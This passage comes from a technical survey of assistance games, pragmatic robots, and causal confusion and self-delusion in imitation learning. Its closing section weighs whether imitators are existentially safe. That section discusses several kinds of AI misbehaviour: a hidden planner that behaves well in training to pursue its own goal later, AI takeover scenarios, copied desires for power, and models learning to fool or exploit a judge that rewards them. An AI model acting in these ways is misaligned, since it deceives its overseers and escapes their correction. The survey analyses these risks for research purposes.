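This fraction can be derived by treating the assistant's policy as a list of pairs, such as "red button, coffee". For each preference, the person uses whichever pair on the list gives the highest reward. A new pair never lowers the total reward, and it helps less if the list already contains good alternatives, a property called *submodularity*. If one adds k pairs, choosing the most useful each time, each addition closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best list of k pairs. After k additions, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 0.37. The real problem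 allows only one response per button, so reaching the same fraction takes a more elaborate algorithm.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game unless RP = NP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. RP contains those that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes", and with a limited chance of wrongly answering "no". If the two were equal, every problem in NP would have such an algorithm, which most computer scientists think is very unlikely. The limit applies even if one planner chooses both players' policies, so better communication would not remove it. It concerns the hardest games, and many practical ones may be much easier.

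The players also have to coordinate. In the researchers' solution, the person's algorithm works out what a joint planner would do and carries out the person's half. The assistant learns from rewards how to respond to each button. It has to adapt whenever the person's half changes, so the person's algorithm rarely changes its plan. The regret then grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), and reducing that average to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

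If the players start with a shared code that translates sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant, the regret grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The same reduction then takes about 100 times as many rounds. With five buttons and five responses, the assistant has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible policies, so the person can specify any of them with five button presses. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate by more than logarithmic factors.

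The theorems assume that the person follows a particular learning algorithm, which real people don't, and that the assistant sees the true reward after every round, as if each user honestly scored each response. They also assume that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins. The researchers show that the guarantee has fundamental limits if preferences can react to what the assistant does, as they might when someone uses an assistant for years.

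### Signalling a goal with one block

A person and a robot can agree much faster if the robot works out what a helpful person would do to communicate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Lazarski and Fisac (2026), illustrates this with a person and a robot stacking blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person places the third and the robot the fourth. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

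A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape then always places the third block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape does so half the time, because either order works. Let b be the robot's initial probability for the wide shape. A block at the side can raise this probability only to the inference ceiling of

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

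If b is 0.25, the robot assigns the wide shape a probability of 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. It still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. If the person put the third block on top instead, the robot would become certain of the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality.

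A pragmatic robot assumes that the person chooses with the robot's response in mind. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one costs 1. The robot imagines a person who is working with a literal robot that makes occasional mistakes (a Boltzmann robot with β = 1). After a block at the side, this imagined robot also puts its own block at the side 40% of the time. After a block on top, it puts its own at the side 88% of the time. The person can therefore expect these points:

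| Person's goal | Third block at the side | Third block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to place the third block on top, since the imagined robot is then more likely to finish correctly. Only someone who wants the wide shape would place it at the side, so when the pragmatic robot sees a block there, its belief that the person wants the wide shape rises from 0.25 to 1, and it completes that shape. Signalling doesn't worsen the result the players can achieve, because they can still get both blocks right whichever shape the person wants. Lazarski and Fisac prove that whenever this holds and every goal has its own signal, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game. Their algorithm checks whether a game meets these conditions. The method doesn't yet apply if several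 goals share a signal.

The belief rises to 1 only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person has β = 5, it rises to about 0.86. The result also depends on how reliable the imagined robot is. If the robot almost never makes mistakes (β = 10), the table's differences between the two placements shrink to about 0.04 points. A person with β = 5 would then choose almost at random, and the belief would rise only from 0.25 to 0.29.

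The pragmatic robot does worse with people who don't teach. Suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape and the rest want the tall one. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 75% of the time. If everyone teaches, the pragmatic robot is always right. If nobody teaches, half of those who want the tall shape place the third block at the side and get the wrong shape, so the pragmatic robot is right 62.5% of the time. The pragmatic robot does better than the literal robot overall if more than a third of people teach.

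Malik and colleagues found a similar effect in their simulated kitchen with four recipes. The players made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the simulated person taught, about 70% of the time when the person was rational but did not teach, and about 40% when the person also made mistakes. A very preliminary pilot study suggested that real people teach when they work with a robot.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that pragmatic robots give people more control even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. A person who gets the wrong shape can learn to signal differently next time, whereas no signal would get the literal robot to build the wide shape. This argument is good when someone uses the robot every day and its mistakes are minor. It is weaker when the first mistake is serious, or when people cannot find out how the robot interprets them.

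### Conversations as assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues end by proposing a way to train language models. The players' actions would be chat messages, and the state would be the conversation so far. The hidden goal would be a written task description drawn from a large collection. One language model would play the user, preferably after training on real conversations, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the program must pass.

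This training would encourage a model to ask questions, because its reward would depend on a whole conversation about a task it isn't shown. The model would also gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, since the judge has access to the real task. If some of the tests were hidden from the user, the training would also encourage the model to look for bugs the user would miss.

Several groups have since tested large parts of this approach. M R and colleagues removed details from complete image descriptions. A simulated user who knew the full description answered only what the assistant asked, and the reward was the share of missing details that the assistant recovered. In their study with pictures, a trained assistant needed fewer questions. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) also hides the user's requirements from the assistant, and subtracts a penalty for the number of turns and the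 length of the messages.

The choice of simulated user matters as much here as it did in Minecraft. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small language model with different simulated users. Each simulated user had a goal that was visible to the judges but not to the assistant. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a language model told to play a user won only 51% of comparisons with the original assistant. One trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%.

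On a benchmark of real requests, a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, but a larger role-playing one did not. Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to role-playing models being predictable and cooperative, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. The largest gains were in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

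Suh and colleagues and M R and colleagues both trained language models with ordinary reinforcement learning, without search or a separate output for the goal. PPO, a similar method, failed in Minecraft, probably because the assistant there had to learn what people want from scratch, whereas a language model can already guess this fairly well before the training starts.

Other researchers have kept an explicit belief about the goal but left out the training. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the list of possible goals grow and shrink during a conversation. A request for cake ingredients might become "vanilla cake for 12" and later gain "no dairy". A language model proposes the goals, compares them in pairs and keeps those that win most often.

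In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, these pairwise comparisons always ranked the right answer first if it was on the list. Asking a model directly for the most likely answer worked at most 63% of the time. But when the model had to come up with the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, no better than simpler methods.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a *conversational assistance game*, in which the reward is the value of the result to the user minus a penalty for reading, answering and correcting messages. Its assistant, REVOIR, guesses several goals the user might have, simulates how the user would answer a possible question under each, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the penalty.

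Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. The right answer gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1. If the conversation ends after the answer, the expected reward is 0.5 for guessing and 0.9 for asking, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong answer, and doing so reduces the reward by only 0.1, the expected reward for guessing is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the assistant should answer straight away.

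REVOIR made this adjustment in tests with ambiguous questions. With one small language model, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it. Giving other assistants more time to reason mostly reduced the number of questions they asked without improving them. In a simulated household, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it only with simulated users. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question whose answer is useful only because it leads to a better question.

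AssistanceZero explicitly predicts the user's goal and searches ahead with that prediction, but none of these methods trains a language model to do both. Their main results concern helpfulness and effort, so they don't show whether the recipe would reduce deception. If the judge knows the real task, a model gets no extra reward for fooling a simulated user, but it can still get more by fooling the judge. Suh and colleagues used different judges for training and for the benchmark because a model can learn to exploit the biases of the judge that rewards it. Hidden software tests are harder to fool, but they can miss things the user cares about, such as whether anyone else can understand the code.

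## Imitators that do not know the demonstrator's goal, from 2019

Training an imitator does not require a simulated person or a way to score the result, as training an assistant like AssistanceZero does. But unknown goals are still a problem, because people act on what they know and want, and recordings may not show it. Pomerleau's van had trouble at forks because the camera image did not show where the driver was going. Since 2019, researchers have worked out what else goes wrong in such cases and how an imitator could recognise that it should ask.

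### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's input shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes, while the second's shows only the road. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on. This is an example of *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them.

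Suppose the driver brakes for ten consecutive frames in every hundred, and a light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it predicts 98% of the driver's actions. A car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking would turn it on. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, since the light predicts braking equally well in all of them.

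To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the information available in five standard tasks. In three Atari games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies cloned with this information either failed completely or needed many more demonstrations to match policies cloned without it. In Pong, these policies predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than those cloned without the information, but scored lower when they played.

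Wang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a realistic driving simulation based on a video game. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted new recordings better than one that didn't. But when it drove in the simulation, it needed 2.9 interventions on average, compared with 1.3 for the other network, and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4, though the collision counts varied a lot.

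As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out by experiment which features influence the expert. Each of n features either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possibilities, or about a billion for the 30 features they used in Pong. They train a single network with random features hidden, so that it can act under any of these possibilities. Then they run it with different features hidden and see which sets lead to high scores, or ask the expert about situations where hiding different features changes the network's action.

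On two simple control tasks, the first approach performed almost as well as imitation without the misleading feature after tens of trial runs. GAIL needed about 1,500 runs to do this on one of the tasks. The second approach needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger, but it did not work in the Atari games. The first approach requires a score for every run, which people who use imitation learning often don't have. Both approaches work best when each feature has a separate meaning, which is not the case in raw images.

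Later methods need less help but cover narrower cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with policies that repeat their previous action, and its method learns entirely from recordings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting situation of the demonstrations to find out which features can safely be hidden from the imitator, and tests this on two simple control problems.

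Causal confusion remains a problem for recent robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists robots that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction they were given. It notes that each such failure has so far needed its own fix, unless developers use the general but more demanding remedy of asking the expert during training, as in DAgger. Some researchers attribute these failures to the shift in conditions between training and use rather than to causal confusion. The two explanations are compatible, since the brake light misleads the car only once the car's own actions control the light.

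### Mistaking one's own guess for evidence

An imitator can also draw false conclusions from its own behaviour. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues explain this in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The imitator learns from many recordings of the expert, in which each box holds the prize half the time, but nobody tells it where the prize is now.

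If the imitator watches the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule correctly tells it that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

When the imitator chooses for itself, it opens each box with probability 0.5, based on the recordings. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this action like one of the expert's, the same calculation makes it certain that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

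The correct update treats the imitator's action as an *intervention*, something set from outside the process that produced the recordings. Causal inference writes this as do(a). For a hidden goal or fact θ, an action a and a result o, the two updates are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a|θ) × P(o|θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o|θ, a)

The second leaves out P(a|θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would take this action. The imitator chose its action without knowing θ, so the action is not evidence about θ, but its result is. Until the box is open, the probability of a prize stays at 0.5. Bayesian IRL and assistance games avoid the mistake because they update on the person's actions, not the robot's.

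The error can even outweigh evidence against the guess. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its belief that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 8%. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the belief rises to

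0.6 × 0.25 / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%

In three runs of 20 rounds with the wrong update, one imitator played the same bad machine 19 times, another mostly played a different bad one, and the third happened to settle on the best. With the correct update, all three imitators were mostly playing the best machine by the end. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the results. The correct imitator samples θ from its current beliefs and acts as an expert with that θ would. Under broad conditions, its policy converges to the expert's.

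A language model that only predicts text has the same problem, because its own earlier words become part of the text it continues. In an imaginary conversation, a fast-food assistant tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, but it soon repeats the claim. In the training data, people who described a menu had usually seen it, so their confident descriptions were good evidence about the menu, unlike the assistant's own. The error is small if the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear. But a new model trained on such output learns the old model's guesses as facts.

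Ortega and colleagues train an imitator to update correctly by letting it act and then asking the expert what they would have done in its place. This resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger matters less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion persists even with perfect predictions and unlimited data.

Recordings alone don't allow this kind of training. If the imitator opens box 2 but the expert in the recording opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened if the expert had opened box 2. Switching to a recording where the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize is in box 2 in all of those. Ortega and colleagues left this case open in 2021 and said solving it would require assumptions about what the expert knew.

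### Working backwards from recordings

More recent methods make such assumptions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses the example of a program that learns to set airline prices from past prices. The pricing experts knew about holidays and events that are missing from the records. Changes in operating costs also affected the prices, but the experts did not know about them when they set the profit margin. The imitator should therefore try to infer the events but not copy the effects of the costs.

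Ordinary cloning mixes the experts' response to bookings with the effect of costs on the price. Suppose the experts add €2 to the price for each extra booking. High costs last for several days, so the costs that raise today's price also raised yesterday's, which reduced bookings. Suppose also that a rise in costs that directly adds €1 to the price goes with one fewer booking, and that costs and demand cause equally large variations in bookings. On average, half of each extra booking then comes from higher demand and half from lower costs, which take €0.50 off the price. Cloning therefore learns to add only €1.50 per booking.

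The solution is to use records from before the current costs arose. If costs more than k days apart are unrelated, older records can help predict today's demand but not today's costs. Shao and colleagues look for a policy π that satisfies

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

where aₜ is the recorded action, hₜ is the history up to now and hₜ₋ₖ is the history up to k steps ago. Among days with similar older records, the effects of the costs cancel out, and the estimate in the example becomes €2. Economists call the older records an *instrumental variable*. In practice, one model generates likely recent histories from the older ones, and the policy trains on these instead of the real ones.

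The method recovers the expert's average action, given what can be inferred from the history about the hidden events. It doesn't recover the events themselves. Averaging is reasonable for prices, but at a fork where half the drivers go left and half go right, it would steer the van between the two roads.

Shao and colleagues prove that, over T steps, the imitator falls short of the expert by at most

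T² × (cνε + 2δ)

Here ε is the fitting error, c depends on the noise, ν is larger when the older records are less informative, and δ measures how much of the expert's private information the history does not reveal. Better fitting reduces only the first term, so the second remains even when ε = 0.

They tested the method on simulated ticket prices and three simulated robots that had to match a target speed only the expert could see. With 40 recordings of 500 steps each, the method came closest to the expert in all four tasks. Ordinary cloning did little better than random choice on ticket prices, even when it could use the history. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the new method did about as well on ticket prices as one that ignored the hidden events.

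The proof assumes that the noise is added to the expert's action and that the designer knows how long the noise lasts. Data generally can't confirm these assumptions. Shao and colleagues say the method doesn't suit every application, and mention healthcare in particular.

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) assume that the designer can draw a diagram of what influences what. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant crosses a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. During the demonstrations, the compass might point east whenever the expert turns right, only because an eastward gust affects both. If the wind changes, an imitator that relies on the compass walks into walls.

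The method uses the diagram to find which measurements the policy can safely use. It keeps the ant's position, joint angles and speeds and drops the compass. It assumes that influences reach back only a few steps and follow the same pattern throughout, which makes it practical for runs of a thousand steps or more. The remaining measurements then go to an ordinary imitation algorithm such as SQIL, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every step in the expert's recordings and 0 for every step of its own. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal after a change in the wind or, for a humanoid robot, in the ground tremors.

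| Maze | Expert | SQIL with diagram | Cloning with diagram | Ordinary cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 90.7% | 77.9% | 0% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 45.0% | 39.8% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 24.7% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

The diagram makes a very large difference for the ant. In the large humanoid maze, even the expert rarely succeeds, and the differences are within the margin of error. During training, when the wind still followed its old pattern, policies that used the compass did about as well as the others, and sometimes better. This is the most worrying result, because a developer who tests an imitator only under the conditions of the demonstrations would see no sign of the problem.

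*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a complete graphical condition for when cloning can match the expert's performance, but the diagram it requires has to come from another source. That diagram is easy to draw for a compass and wind, because how they work is well known, but it would be much harder to draw for a doctor's or a driver's decisions.

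### A conservative imitator

An imitator that can still reach the demonstrator doesn't have to work everything out from recordings. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe one that keeps many possible models of the demonstrator and asks for help when they disagree. Each model is a rule that gives the probability of every action after any history. At each step, the imitator does the following:

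- It weights each model by its prior probability and by how well it predicted the demonstrator's past actions. The imitator's own actions don't count, which prevents self-delusion.
- It ranks the models and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and α = 0.2, it keeps the first two.
- It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it.
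- It uses the probability left over to let the demonstrator choose.

Suppose there are two actions and the two remaining models give them probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). The lowest probability for each action is 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second. These add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2. If the first model is right, the total probability is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64 for the first action and 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 for the second. The second action is then 1.2 times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator acting alone, who would choose it 30% of the time.

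The same reasoning shows that, in general, if the true model is among those kept and the imitator asks with probability q, no action becomes more than 1 + q times as likely as under the demonstrator. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has a probability of zero. In the two-box example, one model predicts that the demonstrator always opens box 1 and the other predicts always box 2, so the lowest probability for each box is zero and the imitator always asks.

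Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of q³ over all time is finite. The imitator may never stop asking completely, but it asks less and less often. They also prove that an event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. If the event has probability p under the demonstrator within t steps, the imitator's probability is at most roughly

t²S / (ln(t²S / 27p))³, where S = A × (24/w + 12) / α³

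A is the number of actions and w is the prior probability of the true model. The formula omits a small correction and applies if the imitator never discards the true model, which has a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Unlike DAgger's guarantee, the theorem applies even if the task can't be restarted after a mistake.

The bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, S is about 5 × 10¹⁵, and the bound falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10 to the power of minus 7 million. With these numbers, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing about any realistic disaster. The limit of 1 + q at each step is much more informative while the imitator seldom asks.

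A small simulation gave much better results than the bounds suggest. In it, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients by deciding on four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent's habits. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent an average of 487 times per run. Clients needed a recommendation in only three of every eight steps, and the imitator asked in about 4% of those. A client would leave once the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes, but no client left.

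In this example the 12 habits are independent, so the program can track each one separately. For a general demonstrator, Cohen and colleagues suggest considering every program whose running time grows no faster than the length of its input, and treating shorter programs as more likely. A computer could do this in principle but not in practice, because there are about 10³⁰ bit strings of length 100, and a program that imitates a person would be far longer.

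The theorems also require the true demonstrator to be on the list, and choosing α requires an estimate of w. Each model can use only the history that the imitator sees, so although the imitator can handle uncertainty about a fixed goal, it can't handle private information that keeps changing. If the prize moved every round and only the demonstrator saw where, the demonstrator's choices would look like coin flips. The imitator would learn to flip a coin, stop asking and get the frog half the time.

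Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) had already tried a more practical version of the idea in *EnsembleDAgger*. They train five or ten neural networks on the same demonstrations. During further training, the learner may act only if the networks' answers are close together (the *doubt rule*) and their average is close to what the expert would do (the *discrepancy rule*). Otherwise the expert acts. They add all the expert's answers to the training data, as in DAgger.

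On a simulated pendulum, the doubt rule let the learner act mainly in situations similar to the demonstrations. The discrepancy rule also let it act in unfamiliar and often dangerous situations where it agreed with the expert by chance. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the doubt rule produced better learners for the same loss of performance during training. Using both rules made training even safer, but usually didn't improve the learner.

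EnsembleDAgger takes little compute to run, but no theorem supports it. It assumes that unfamiliar situations are the dangerous ones, which fails if the expert regularly has to pass close to danger. It also assumes that the expert usually has one preferred action. At a fork where half the demonstrations go left and half go right, Cohen and colleagues' imitator would choose one of the roads, but every network in EnsembleDAgger may learn to drive straight on. The networks' outputs then match, so the doubt rule does not trigger.

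### Whether copying people is safe

Some researchers hope that imitation avoids the dangers of a wrong objective, since an accurate copy of a person should be about as dangerous as that person. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators would very probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and caused extinction would therefore be imitating people extremely poorly, which training discourages.

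Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments against this view. Three concern a planner that might arise inside the imitator:

- Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that whatever makes these decisions might seek power to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a planner would only need to understand its effects on the computation, since it would never have seen an effect on the outside world.
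- In 2023 Yudkowsky added that a system able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a simulated plan to send an email sends nothing.
- Hubinger and colleagues described a planner that behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. In an imitator, such a planner would do nothing during training except approve the imitation. Cohen and Hutter expect training to replace it with something that always approves, but they concede that this depends on the design of the network.

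The other three concern how the imitator might interpret its data. Krueger suggested that "achieve X" is a simpler description of people's actions than "achieve X as a human would". Cohen and Hutter point out that no human behaviour looks like taking over the world to ensure X, so a capable imitator could tell the two descriptions apart. Branwen imagined a model that continues a story about an AI takeover, but human authors can't write a plan that would work. Christiano argued that the imitator might attribute its data to distant intelligent beings who plant well-timed errors, a theory that Cohen and Hutter consider needlessly complicated.

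These replies are fairly persuasive for a system that really does act like a person. The history of failed attempts at world domination is weaker evidence, because nobody has had the means, so the argument depends mostly on people's reluctance to cause extinction. However, the brake-light policy matched 98% of a driver's actions and then did something no driver would do. That failure was incompetence rather than a bid for power, but it shows that accuracy on recordings doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour in situations nobody has recorded, such as being one of a million copies working together.

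Russell disagrees that copying people gives machines suitable goals. In the talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), he distinguishes *common* goals from *indexical* ones. A common goal, such as mitigating climate change, satisfies everyone no matter who achieves it. An indexical goal depends on who has it. Someone who wants to drink coffee gains nothing if the robot drinks it, and it matters greatly whether a person or a robot wants to rule the universe. Russell concludes that "imitation learning is not alignment" because people have many indexical goals.

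This is the coffee problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in ordinary IRL, and their fix was to score each action by what it achieves for the person. That fix does not apply to a pure imitator, which has no such score. Still, Russell is partly answering a different question from Cohen and Hutter. A perfect copy of a selfish person could commit fraud or seek power without threatening humanity's survival. Russell warns that copied goals become arbitrarily bad as systems get more capable. This holds only if the system pursues those goals more effectively than people do, and better imitation alone would only make it more like a person.

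Reinforcement learning can supply that extra ability. Developers of language models usually apply it after imitation, and Cohen and Hutter don't extend their argument to the resulting models. They think the extinction risk is much greater from agents that plan over the long term and are trained for competence. RLHF in effect multiplies the imitator's probabilities by exp(r/λ) and rescales them, where r is the reward and λ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the imitator. Suppose the imitator would take a dangerous action once in a million times, and a flawed reward scores it 5 points above everything else. With λ = 1, its probability rises to about 1 in 7,000. With λ = 0.2, the model takes it almost every time. Starting from a safe imitator therefore helps only if the reward can't outweigh the penalty.

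The reward matters more here than the algorithm. SQIL and GAIL also use reinforcement learning, but they reward the agent for resembling the expert. Strictly, Cohen and Hutter's argument still doesn't cover them, because it is about supervised learning.

Feedback could also remove some of the goals Russell worries about. Raters would mark down an assistant that wanted the coffee for itself. But they can only penalise what they notice, and a copied desire for influence might survive if it helped the model score well. A comment on the LessWrong post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes the optimistic view that, because such systems start by imitating humans, they may keep human-like goals as they become more capable. Neither Russell's talk nor Cohen and Hutter's paper measures experimentally how much of the imitation survives.
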